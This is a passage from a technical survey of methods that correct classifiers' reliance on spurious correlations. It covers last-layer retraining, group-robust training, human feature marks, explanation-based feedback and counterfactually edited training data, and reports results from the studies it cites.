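Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to use far fewer group labels. The last layer of a network combines features that the earlier layers compute, much as the two-cue model combines shape and background. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network as usual, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small set where all groups are equally common. The background doesn't predict the bird in that set, so using it would do little to reduce the new layer's error.

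This can work only if the earlier layers have learned the valid cue, as they had on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. On Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph images, they found that a new last layer could predict the class from the photograph with high accuracy if the digit predicted the class in 99% of training images instead of all of them.

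Sometimes the valid cue does not reach the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. Retraining only the last layer can also be a weak correction. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network on images where shape and texture indicated different answers, and 21.4% of its decisions followed the shape. Fitting a new last layer to images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

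More recent work has focused on the quality of the data in the rare groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Group DRO assumes the training examples represent each group well. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not represent all such birds. Jo and colleagues therefore train the model to withstand plausible changes within each group, allowing for larger changes in smaller groups.

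Wrong labels are another danger, because Group DRO can give a lot of weight to a few rare examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images, and introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in the rare groups.

Group methods also become harder to use when there are several spurious cues, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues in support of a rival method. If three cues each independently mislead in 5% of images, all three would mislead in only about one image in a dataset of 10,000. The section "What happens when correction methods are tested on the same data?" covers how Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting perform with such tiny groups.

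### How many group labels are enough?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared methods that use different amounts of group information. Just Train Twice trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Spread Spurious Attribute uses a small set of examples with group labels to estimate the groups of the rest.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
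|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set, to estimate the other groups and choose settings | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation set, to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |

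Labelling the groups in the much larger training set brought little or no further benefit on these datasets. But the comparison understates the work often needed. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each kind appear on the unusual background, compared with 5% in training. Somebody with only ordinary photographs would first have to find or make enough with unusual backgrounds. Even Just Train Twice, which infers the rare cases during training, uses group labels to choose its settings.

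Newer methods need only a few labels per group. For *SpurCon* (2026), researchers labelled ten images per group by hand, or 40 for a dataset with four groups. A program then used these to estimate the value of the spurious cue in all the other images. It ranked a random image with the cue above a random one without it 95.4% of the time on Waterbirds, 97.3% on chest X-rays and 80.9% on photographs of skin lesions. More hand labels helped only marginally. Worst-group accuracy was less affected by errors added to the hand labels than by errors added to the program's estimates, so occasional human mistakes may matter less than poor estimation.

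In *SLIM*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) ask people about the model's attention (the parts of an image that influence its answer) instead of asking for group labels. They use the answers to select a smaller training set with a better balance of features. Their results matched or exceeded those of leading methods with human input on fewer than 3% of examples, which would be at most 143 images for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. People can also write rules that generate labels in bulk ("What does stating a rule fix, and how can a model obey the rule and still fail?").

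### When nobody knows which groups matter

Group labels help with the cue they describe, but not necessarily with others. Kirichenko and colleagues gave an ImageNet network a new last layer, fitted to images from an existing dataset that pairs objects with random backgrounds. The network became much better at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. It improved only slightly on images that differed from its training data mainly in ways other than background, even when they fitted the layer to all 45,000 training images. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO can maintain high worst-group accuracy when the groups are imperfectly specified, but someone still needs a rough idea of the problem.

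One alternative is to look for signs of failure in the model itself. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the model's uncertainty to identify and reduce its reliance on spurious cues, without group labels. Other approaches try to discover the groups automatically ("What happens when correction methods are tested on the same data?").

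Another approach is to ask people what is missing from the data. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. It may fail at a drug rehabilitation centre with many smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. If an annotator suggests that a thin patient with heart disease may be a smoker, an engineer can use this to prepare the model for a population with more smokers.

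Srivastava and colleagues showed crowdworkers training examples with the right answers and asked open questions about them. A program turned their replies into lists of numbers to measure how similar they were. Training then minimised the loss on whichever sufficiently large part of the data had the highest loss, keeping examples with similar features and replies together. Nobody had to define groups in advance, and the finished model did not need the replies.

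Srivastava and colleagues first tested this with 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a 10% chance of being upside down and a 10% chance of having a part missing, while every test image was upside down. The workers answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without knowing which changes were possible. A simple classifier reached 43% accuracy with standard training, 48% with the workers' replies, and 52% with the true transformations in place of the replies. Shuffling the replies among the images reduced accuracy to 42%, so the improvement came from what the workers wrote.

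The second test used records of police stops in New York from 2003 to 2014. The model had to predict whether a stop led to an arrest, and the unrecorded variable was the stop's location. In the training data, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, while all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers read each stop's description and outcome, then said what they thought had led to that outcome. Their replies raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the improvement that the true locations gave. Shuffled replies again gave no improvement.

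It is less clear what the workers knew about location. A model given only the details police had recorded predicted the borough correctly 61.3% of the time. Adding the words from the workers' replies raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. The workers had seen the outcome before they replied, so some of the extra information in their replies may have come from it.

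### Labels on examples written to fool a model

People can also look for a model's weaknesses by writing examples that it gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote natural language inference examples to fool a model over three rounds, and researchers trained a new model after each round. Training on these examples gave the best scores at the time on several popular benchmarks. Dynabench later provided an online interface for collecting such examples.

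*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trying to fool a model produces better training data. Using the Dynabench interface, the researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, another language model, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the workers used the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each success. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

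Training on the adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial questions. After this training, RoBERTa, a third language model, gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of an earlier set of questions written to fool RoBERTa models, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. But on 12 varied outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

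The incentive to fool the model seems to have narrowed the range of questions. In one set of questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set of ordinary questions. BERT may have been good at questions about dates, which would have given the writers a reason to avoid them. A random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those that failed to fool the model, generally gave better training data than the successful questions alone. On the biomedical questions, this raised BERT's score from 23.5% to 30.3%. Adversarial questions did help on a dataset that requires numerical reasoning, but people had written that dataset to fool models too.

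Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions, and their result may change over many rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed data collection for 20 rounds. Ordinary examples raised accuracy faster at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Adversarial examples gave better results in the long run, especially when the researchers updated the model after each round, so that writers had to find new weaknesses.

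## Does it help to mark which evidence should count?

In a typical photograph of a waterbird, the background matches the label as well as the bird does, so the label alone doesn't indicate which one a model should use. With feature feedback, a person can also mark which of the two should count.

People usually give these marks after seeing an explanation of what the model did. Researchers call this explanatory interactive learning, and Friedrich and colleagues divide it into four steps:

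1. **Select.** A program picks an example, either at random or by a rule such as uncertainty sampling.
2. **Explain.** The model predicts an answer, and an explanation method estimates which parts of the input influenced it. For images, the result is usually a heatmap.
3. **Obtain.** A person checks the answer and the heatmap, and corrects whatever is wrong with either.
4. **Revise.** An engineer retrains the model using the corrections.

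The steps repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out. Checking the heatmap matters because a model can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose an X-ray model correctly reports pneumonia but relies on the metal token. The person has no wrong label to correct, but can still mark the token as irrelevant.

These experiments often use three explanation methods. Input gradients measure how much the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM produces a coarser heatmap from a late layer of an image network. LIME alters parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

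### Penalising the wrong evidence

The best-known way to use the marks is a method called "right for the right reasons" (RRR). It adds a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_pred + λ Σₙ Σ_d (M_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

Here n indexes the examples, d indexes the parts of each input, such as pixels, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. M_nd is 1 if the person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the predictions are to that part, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which applies only to parts marked as irrelevant.

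*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) gives a simpler form for a single known cue, which suits the two-cue bird example. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its sensitivity to the background x₂ is w₂. Training then minimises:

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λw₂²

Only (1, 0) makes both terms zero, so any positive λ leads to a model that uses only the bird's shape, given enough training.

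The choice of λ matters more when the spurious cue improves accuracy. In Kaushik and colleagues' model with noisy measurement, the weights without a penalty were (0.6, 0.2), where the second weight, w₂, is on the spurious cue. Adding λw₂² to the average squared error gives w₂ = 1/(5 + 3λ), which is 0.125 when λ is 1 and about 0.03 when λ is 10. A larger λ reduces the model's use of the cue, but no finite λ removes it.

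A network can also lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, including the valid cue. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by dividing the sensitivity to irrelevant parts by the total sensitivity. In the bird example, the penalty becomes w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²), which stays the same if both weights shrink by the same factor.

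The alternative is to reward the model for using the right evidence. In Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), a person marks the parts that should count, and training pushes the model's heatmap towards those marks. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people usually find it easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant. They also warn that a rewarded model may still use a spurious cue. For example, a reward for any w₁ of at least 0.5 would leave the weights at (0.5, 0.5). With penalties, the model may switch to another spurious cue, as in the earlier lighting example.

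### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods, including RRR and HINT. Three of the others penalise marked regions using different explanation methods. RRR-G uses Grad-CAM. Right for Better Reasons (RBR) uses influence functions, which estimate how changes to a training example would affect the model. Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP) tracks a region's contribution through the layers of the network. The sixth method, CounterExamples (CE), turns each mark into a new training image, with the marked region randomised and the right label attached.

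The two main datasets are DecoyMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and DecoyFMNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing. Each image has a small grey square in one corner, whose shade indicates the right answer in the training images but is random in the test images. The program that added the squares could also mark all 60,000 training images perfectly, so nobody marked them by hand. The third dataset, ISIC19, contains about 21,000 real images of skin lesions. Some lesions have coloured patches beside them, which are a known spurious cue, and Friedrich and colleagues excluded images with patches from the main test set.

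| Method | Use of the marks | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | Penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | Penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | Penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | Reward | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | New training images | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

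Networks trained without any squares reached 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing, so RRR removed essentially all of the damage. HINT gained nothing on the clothing, but this may be due more to its settings than to rewards in general. When Friedrich and colleagues gave HINT only half of each correct mark, it gained 21 points on the same dataset.

No method raised accuracy on the skin images, possibly because the patches were not the only spurious cue. Heatmaps of a corrected model showed that it also responded to dark corners in the images, which nobody had marked.

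The results on digits and clothing are probably optimistic too, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the penalty weights by accuracy on the test images, where the squares no longer predicted the answer. A developer without such images would have to choose the weights some other way.

### How many marks, and how good?

RRR needed only a few dozen marked images to stop the network relying on the grey squares, while CE needed considerably more. RRR may have needed so few because the cue was always a grey square in a corner, so a few dozen examples covered most of its variation. Compared with an uncorrected network, training took about twice as long with CE, about five times as long with RRR, and up to 13 times as long with RBR.

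RRR kept most of its gain when the marks were incomplete. With marks that covered only half of each square, it gained 19.6 points on the digits, compared with 19.9 from full marks, and 24.2 points on the clothing, compared with 31.1. CE depended much more on complete marks, and its gain on the clothing fell from 29.4 points to 3.4. Its new training images still contained the other half of each square, so the network could keep using it.

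Friedrich and colleagues also tried meaningless marks, which covered neither the square nor the object. These marks made little difference to RRR and CE, as they should. But CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with meaningless marks and 18.2 with correct ones, so the content of the marks can explain little of its improvement there. RBR lost 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothing with meaningless marks. Every mark in this test was meaningless, a much harsher condition than occasional human mistakes.

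If an expert can mark only a few cases, choosing them well may help. Younesian and colleagues work with graph neural networks, which classify structures made of connected points. They suggest asking experts about cases where the explanation concentrates on a few points, because a network that has learned a simple shortcut may rely on it confidently. This could expose the confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses.

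So far the evidence for this strategy is weak. Younesian and colleagues tested it on four types of network and two datasets, using evidence already known to be correct in place of an expert's marks. The strategy beat random choice in four of the eight comparisons, and results varied widely between runs. Marking every training example had clearer benefits. On images of digits converted into graphs, it raised one network's accuracy from 0.2% to 33.4%, although another's fell from 31.5% to 30.7%.

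### When only the explanation improves

A correction can make a model's heatmap look right without improving its answers. On the skin images, Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR-G reduced the share of the spurious region highlighted by Grad-CAM from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The result also depended on the explanation method. After RRR training on the digits, input gradients showed no reliance on the squares, but LIME still highlighted 32.1% of their area, down from 59.8%. RRR trains on input gradients, so they are the measure most likely to make it look successful.

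Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether the same marks work better when used to change the training images instead of the explanation. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious cues: a coloured patch, a background type that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The marks were exact outlines of the clothing, which the researchers had because they built the images themselves.

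Two of their methods trained the explanation, either by penalising sensitivity outside the outline or by making the heatmap match it. These moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heatmap's weight onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue became random. Another method, Sufficiency, also trained the network on copies of the images that showed only the clothing, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These gains are much smaller than those of Friedrich and colleagues, probably in part because some of the datasets had a weak spurious cue or none, which left little to correct.

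Sufficiency worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, because keeping only the clothing removes both. It was less reliable against the tint, which also covers the clothing. Marking regions can isolate a cue that has its own location, such as a hospital tag, but it cannot separate a lesion from the colour cast of the camera that photographed it.

Heatmaps also do not reliably show whether a correction has worked. In one test with a strongly correlated background, Sufficiency improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but all six explanation methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tried became less accurate at identifying what influenced the network's predictions.

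### Marks on text

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, used film reviews in which human annotators had marked the phrases that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They trained BERT and ELECTRA on 1,200 reviews to predict both the reviewer's opinion and the marked words, then tested the models on other kinds of text. The table compares training without marks to training with marks on 300 of the 1,200 reviews.

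| Test data | BERT, no marks | BERT, 25% marked | ELECTRA, no marks | ELECTRA, 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (in-distribution) | 85.9% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1% | 85.3% | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Tweets | 70.6% | 77.8% | 67.5% | 70.5% |

The marks made little difference on film reviews, but most out-of-distribution scores rose by several points. Marking all 1,200 reviews was not clearly better than marking 300. For instance, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was slightly lower with 1,200 marked reviews (83.5%) than with 300.

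Katakkar and colleagues also tried a stricter method, in which one model picks out words similar to the ones people highlighted and another receives only those words. With every review marked, this raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 79.0% to 94.7%, but accuracy on tweets fell slightly, from 67.5% to 66.7%.

The marks did not help with natural language inference. On one outside dataset, BERT scored 69.7 without marks and 68.1 with them, while ELECTRA's score fell from 86.5 to 81.9. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that this is because what a word is evidence for in inference depends on the sentences being combined. "Amazing" is praise in a review of almost anything, so learning to rely on it helps with new kinds of reviews, but "sleeping" may support a conclusion in one pair of sentences and contradict it in another.

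They support this explanation by measuring the share of the vocabulary that people highlighted at least once, which was about 21% for film reviews and 80% for inference. If people highlight most words at some point, the marks do little to narrow down what matters. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing only two tasks. The sentences in inference datasets are also much shorter than film reviews, which could by itself raise the share of words highlighted.

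### Can people find the fault in an explanation?

Explanatory interactive learning assumes that people can tell from an explanation when a model relies on the wrong evidence. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with a heatmap, a ranking of concepts by their importance to the model, the training examples that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues.

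Without a warning, participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but they didn't lead people to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for people shown concept rankings and stayed at 3 for those shown heatmaps. Concept rankings have an advantage here because somebody must name a concept before the method can measure it, so the list can already include the suspected cue.

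Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from models that relied on a known cue with those from models that did not. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps could reveal reliance on a hospital tag. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a person might correct a fault that did not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

A heatmap also cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. When the model misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM did not reveal the cause. The researchers had to trace the error back to the training images to find it.

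Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that the earlier study's measures of similarity between explanations are hard to interpret, since heatmaps of pure noise can score almost as well as ideal ones. Instead, they trained a program to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it relied on a spurious cue. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. It could do this even with images that lacked the cue, where a person would see nothing unusual.

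This shows that heatmaps contain information that people miss, but it does not solve the problem of unknown cues. Cardozo and colleagues trained their program on 70 models that relied on a particular cue and 70 that did not, and a developer would need to know the cue already to build those models.

Other tools try to make patterns easier for people to notice. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that group similar heatmaps so an expert can review them together. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that isolates the sounds that influenced a classifier and has AI models describe them. A language model then lists the recurring concepts, and a person checks the list for any that should not matter.

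People do better when they know what the right evidence is. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. On average, their boxes covered about 76% of the correct area in the first study and 78% in the second. Coverage fell to about 69% when the model's box was wrong. The order in which people saw good and bad boxes made little difference.

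The model in these studies was fictitious, so Pesenti and colleagues could not test whether the corrections would have improved it. RRR's results with half-complete marks suggest that boxes of this quality could be useful. But participants were told to look for a face, whereas a radiologist checking an X-ray model may first have to work out that the metal token is the problem.

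## Do edited counterexamples teach more than marks?

A mark shows a model which words in a text matter, and an edit also shows how the right answer changes when those words change. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, the text still made sense, and nothing changed unnecessarily. Researchers call a training set that combines originals with such edits counterfactually augmented data.

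Workers reversed the sentiment of the reviews in many ways, such as replacing adjectives, changing star ratings, putting praise in sarcastic quotation marks, and turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". The researchers checked every edit and rejected about 2%.

### How an edit breaks the link between genre and verdict

Suppose a review reads: "A horror film with a dull script and awful acting. 3 stars out of 10." An editor might change it to: "A horror film with a clever script and superb acting. 8 stars out of 10." The edit reverses the verdict but keeps the words "horror" and "script".

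In the original reviews, both of these words were more common in negative reviews, and a simple linear classifier learned to treat them as signs of a bad film. Suppose 80 of 100 horror reviews in a training set are negative. Editing all 100 to reverse their verdicts adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The training set now contains 100 positive and 100 negative horror reviews, so the word "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. The same happens to every word the editors leave alone. "Awful" remains useful because editors remove it when they make a review positive.

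As with the unnoticed lighting in the bird example, the editors don't have to know which shortcut the model relies on.

Kaushik and colleagues compared 3,400 original reviews with a set of the same size that was half originals and half edits. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier based only on which words appear.

| Model and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
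|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| SVM, half edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, half edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are partly misleading, because the test edits came from the same pool of workers following the same instructions. A BERT model distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits have a recognisable style. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are better evidence. The edits raised accuracy on these by two to six points and lowered it on ordinary film reviews by less than two.

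### Does it matter that people chose the words?

In the later study that contains the noisy-measurement model described earlier, Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the editors had picked out valid cues. They replaced either the words the editors had changed or all the other words in the original reviews with random words, then trained classifiers on the damaged reviews.

| Classifier | Words replaced in training | Change on film reviews | Change on Yelp |
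|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Those the editors changed | about −11 points | −28.7 points |
| SVM | All others | about −10 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT | Those the editors changed | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

On film reviews, the two kinds of damage hurt performance about equally. On Yelp, losing the editors' words hurt it far more, as one would expect if those words carry over to other kinds of review and the rest often do not.

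This supports human judgement, but it doesn't show that edits are better than marks. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test on reviews in which people had only highlighted phrases and found a similar pattern. Longformer, a language model for long texts, lost 26.4 points on Yelp when noise replaced the highlighted phrases and gained 3.9 when the noise replaced everything else. The pattern did not appear when automatic explanation methods chose the words.

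The same study compared human edits with those of four style-transfer programs, which try to reverse a review's verdict while keeping its content. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the programs' edits. Training on the same number of reviews, all unedited, gave 80.0%, only 3.3 points below human edits. Much of the gap between human and automatic edits therefore comes from automatic edits that did harm. The programs date from 2017 to 2020, and newer language models write much better edits.

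### Edits that miss some of the valid cues

The results are worse for natural language inference. Workers rewrote one sentence of each pair twice, once for each of the other two possible labels, then did the same with the other sentence. BERT did much better on edited pairs when its training data included these edits. With 8,300 training examples in either case, its accuracy on pairs with an edited first sentence was 64.6% with edits and 44.6% without.

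In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether this improvement carried over to unedited sentences from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on either the same 8,300 examples or 8,300 ordinary ones, and the edited data gave no advantage. Training on the edited data did give better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but adding ordinary new examples would have helped just as much.

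In one test by Huang and colleagues, models trained with edits did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the right answer unchanged. The edited data were also more repetitive, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

Joshi and He (2021) explain these failures with an example pair of sentences in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also work, but the editor only needs one change.

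In the two-cue model, let x₁ be +1 if the verb in the second sentence fits the first sentence and −1 if it does not, and define x₂ the same way for the number. Suppose both cues always agree with the answer in the original data, so training gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). If every edit changes the verb and leaves the number alone, the edits add the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1 and the weights become (1, 0). Now suppose the second sentence gets only the number wrong, saying that three children are eating, so the right answer is −1, for contradiction. The model trained without edits scores 0, which favours neither answer, but the one trained with them scores +1 and is wrong. The edits taught the model to ignore the number, just as they taught it to ignore "horror".

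Joshi and He found this effect in real data by sorting edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words and adding negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on negations, compared with 69.3% after training on 1,400 ordinary examples. Including more types of edit in the same number of examples raised accuracy on outside data. Collecting more edits in the usual way was less useful, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data gave better results.

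Editors can also introduce a shortcut. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and negation was an even stronger sign of contradiction in the edited data than in the originals. On sentence pairs from outside the dataset that contained a negation word but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

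This may be less of a problem for film reviews because reversing one usually takes several changes, and editors choose different ones. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either were changed by both, falling to 16% for the longest reviews. A collection of edited reviews therefore covers many valid cues, even if each edit is minimal. Marks have the same weakness with inference, where Katakkar and colleagues also found no benefit from them.

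### Marks and edits on the same reviews

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared edited counterexamples with marks directly in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*. Annotators marked the phrases that explained each film review's verdict. A program then made extra training examples by replacing some of the unmarked words and keeping the label. After RoBERTa was trained on these examples, annotators checked which phrases had influenced it most. If the model had relied on an irrelevant phrase, the program replaced that phrase in new examples. If the model had overlooked a relevant phrase, the program added the sentence containing it as a separate example.

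| Training data | Film reviews | Tweets | Film-review excerpts | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,707 reviews and 1,707 human edits | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 reviews with labels only | 88.6% | 78.6% | 80.5% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| 100 reviews with marks and corrections | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |

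On the four outside datasets, training on 100 marked reviews matched or beat training on the full set with human edits. Marking a review took 184 seconds on average, while editing one had taken Kaushik and colleagues' workers about 300. Lu and colleagues calculate from these figures that their method is about 28 times more efficient.

That figure overstates the benefit of the marks. Training on the 100 reviews with labels alone also worked about as well as training on the edited set for most outside data, and much better for tweets. Compared with those labels, the marks and corrections added between 0.7 and 1.9 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Still, marking a review takes about 40% less time than editing it and seems to help at least as much. Edits also appear to add little to a stronger pretrained model. In the table, adding 1,707 of them to RoBERTa's training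 data improved no outside score by more than 0.2 points. Joshi and He found something similar in natural language inference, where edits made almost no difference to BERT and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Edits look better when they are cheap compared with new examples. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had crowdworkers edit yes-or-no questions about short passages. An edited question cost $0.20, and they assumed that a new one would cost $0.60. At those prices, $900 buys 1,500 new questions, or 750 new questions and 2,250 edits. The second option did about 10% better on questions edited by experts and 5% better on questions from another dataset, although these test sets had only 339 and 260 questions. Edits were worth buying when they cost less than about 60% as much as new questions, and when the two cost the same, they worked about equally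 well. For natural language inference, Joshi and He cite evidence that an edit costs about as much as a new example, so editing would not save money there.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can now produce the edits. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text to change a classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the language model receives feedback, such as a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, and tries again. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained with edits from a 7-billion-parameter model. The last row gives the best result in each column across several kinds of feedback.

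| Edits added to training | Film reviews | Human-edited film reviews | Inference | Human-edited inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Human | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Language model | 93.1% | 90.9% | 44.1% | 36.9% |

On film reviews, the automatic edits were almost as good as the human ones. On inference, where the table covers edits to the second sentence, they were much worse. One likely reason is that the program accepts an edit when the classifier's prediction changes, even if the correct answer stays the same. A reworded sentence can fool the classifier without contradicting anything and enter the training data with a wrong label.

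*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) also found mixed results. Edits by language models generally improved topic classification across languages. In natural language inference, the edits made models less robust in English but more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

Minimal edits may not be the best choice when a program makes them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a program to rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than human minimal edits. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a freer rewrite changes more of the valid cues at once. Most of this work trains fairly small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models on such edits has received little attention.

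Edits can also help without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), a person names the spurious cue and its possible values. For each new input, an editor produces one version per value, and a program averages the model's predictions across them.

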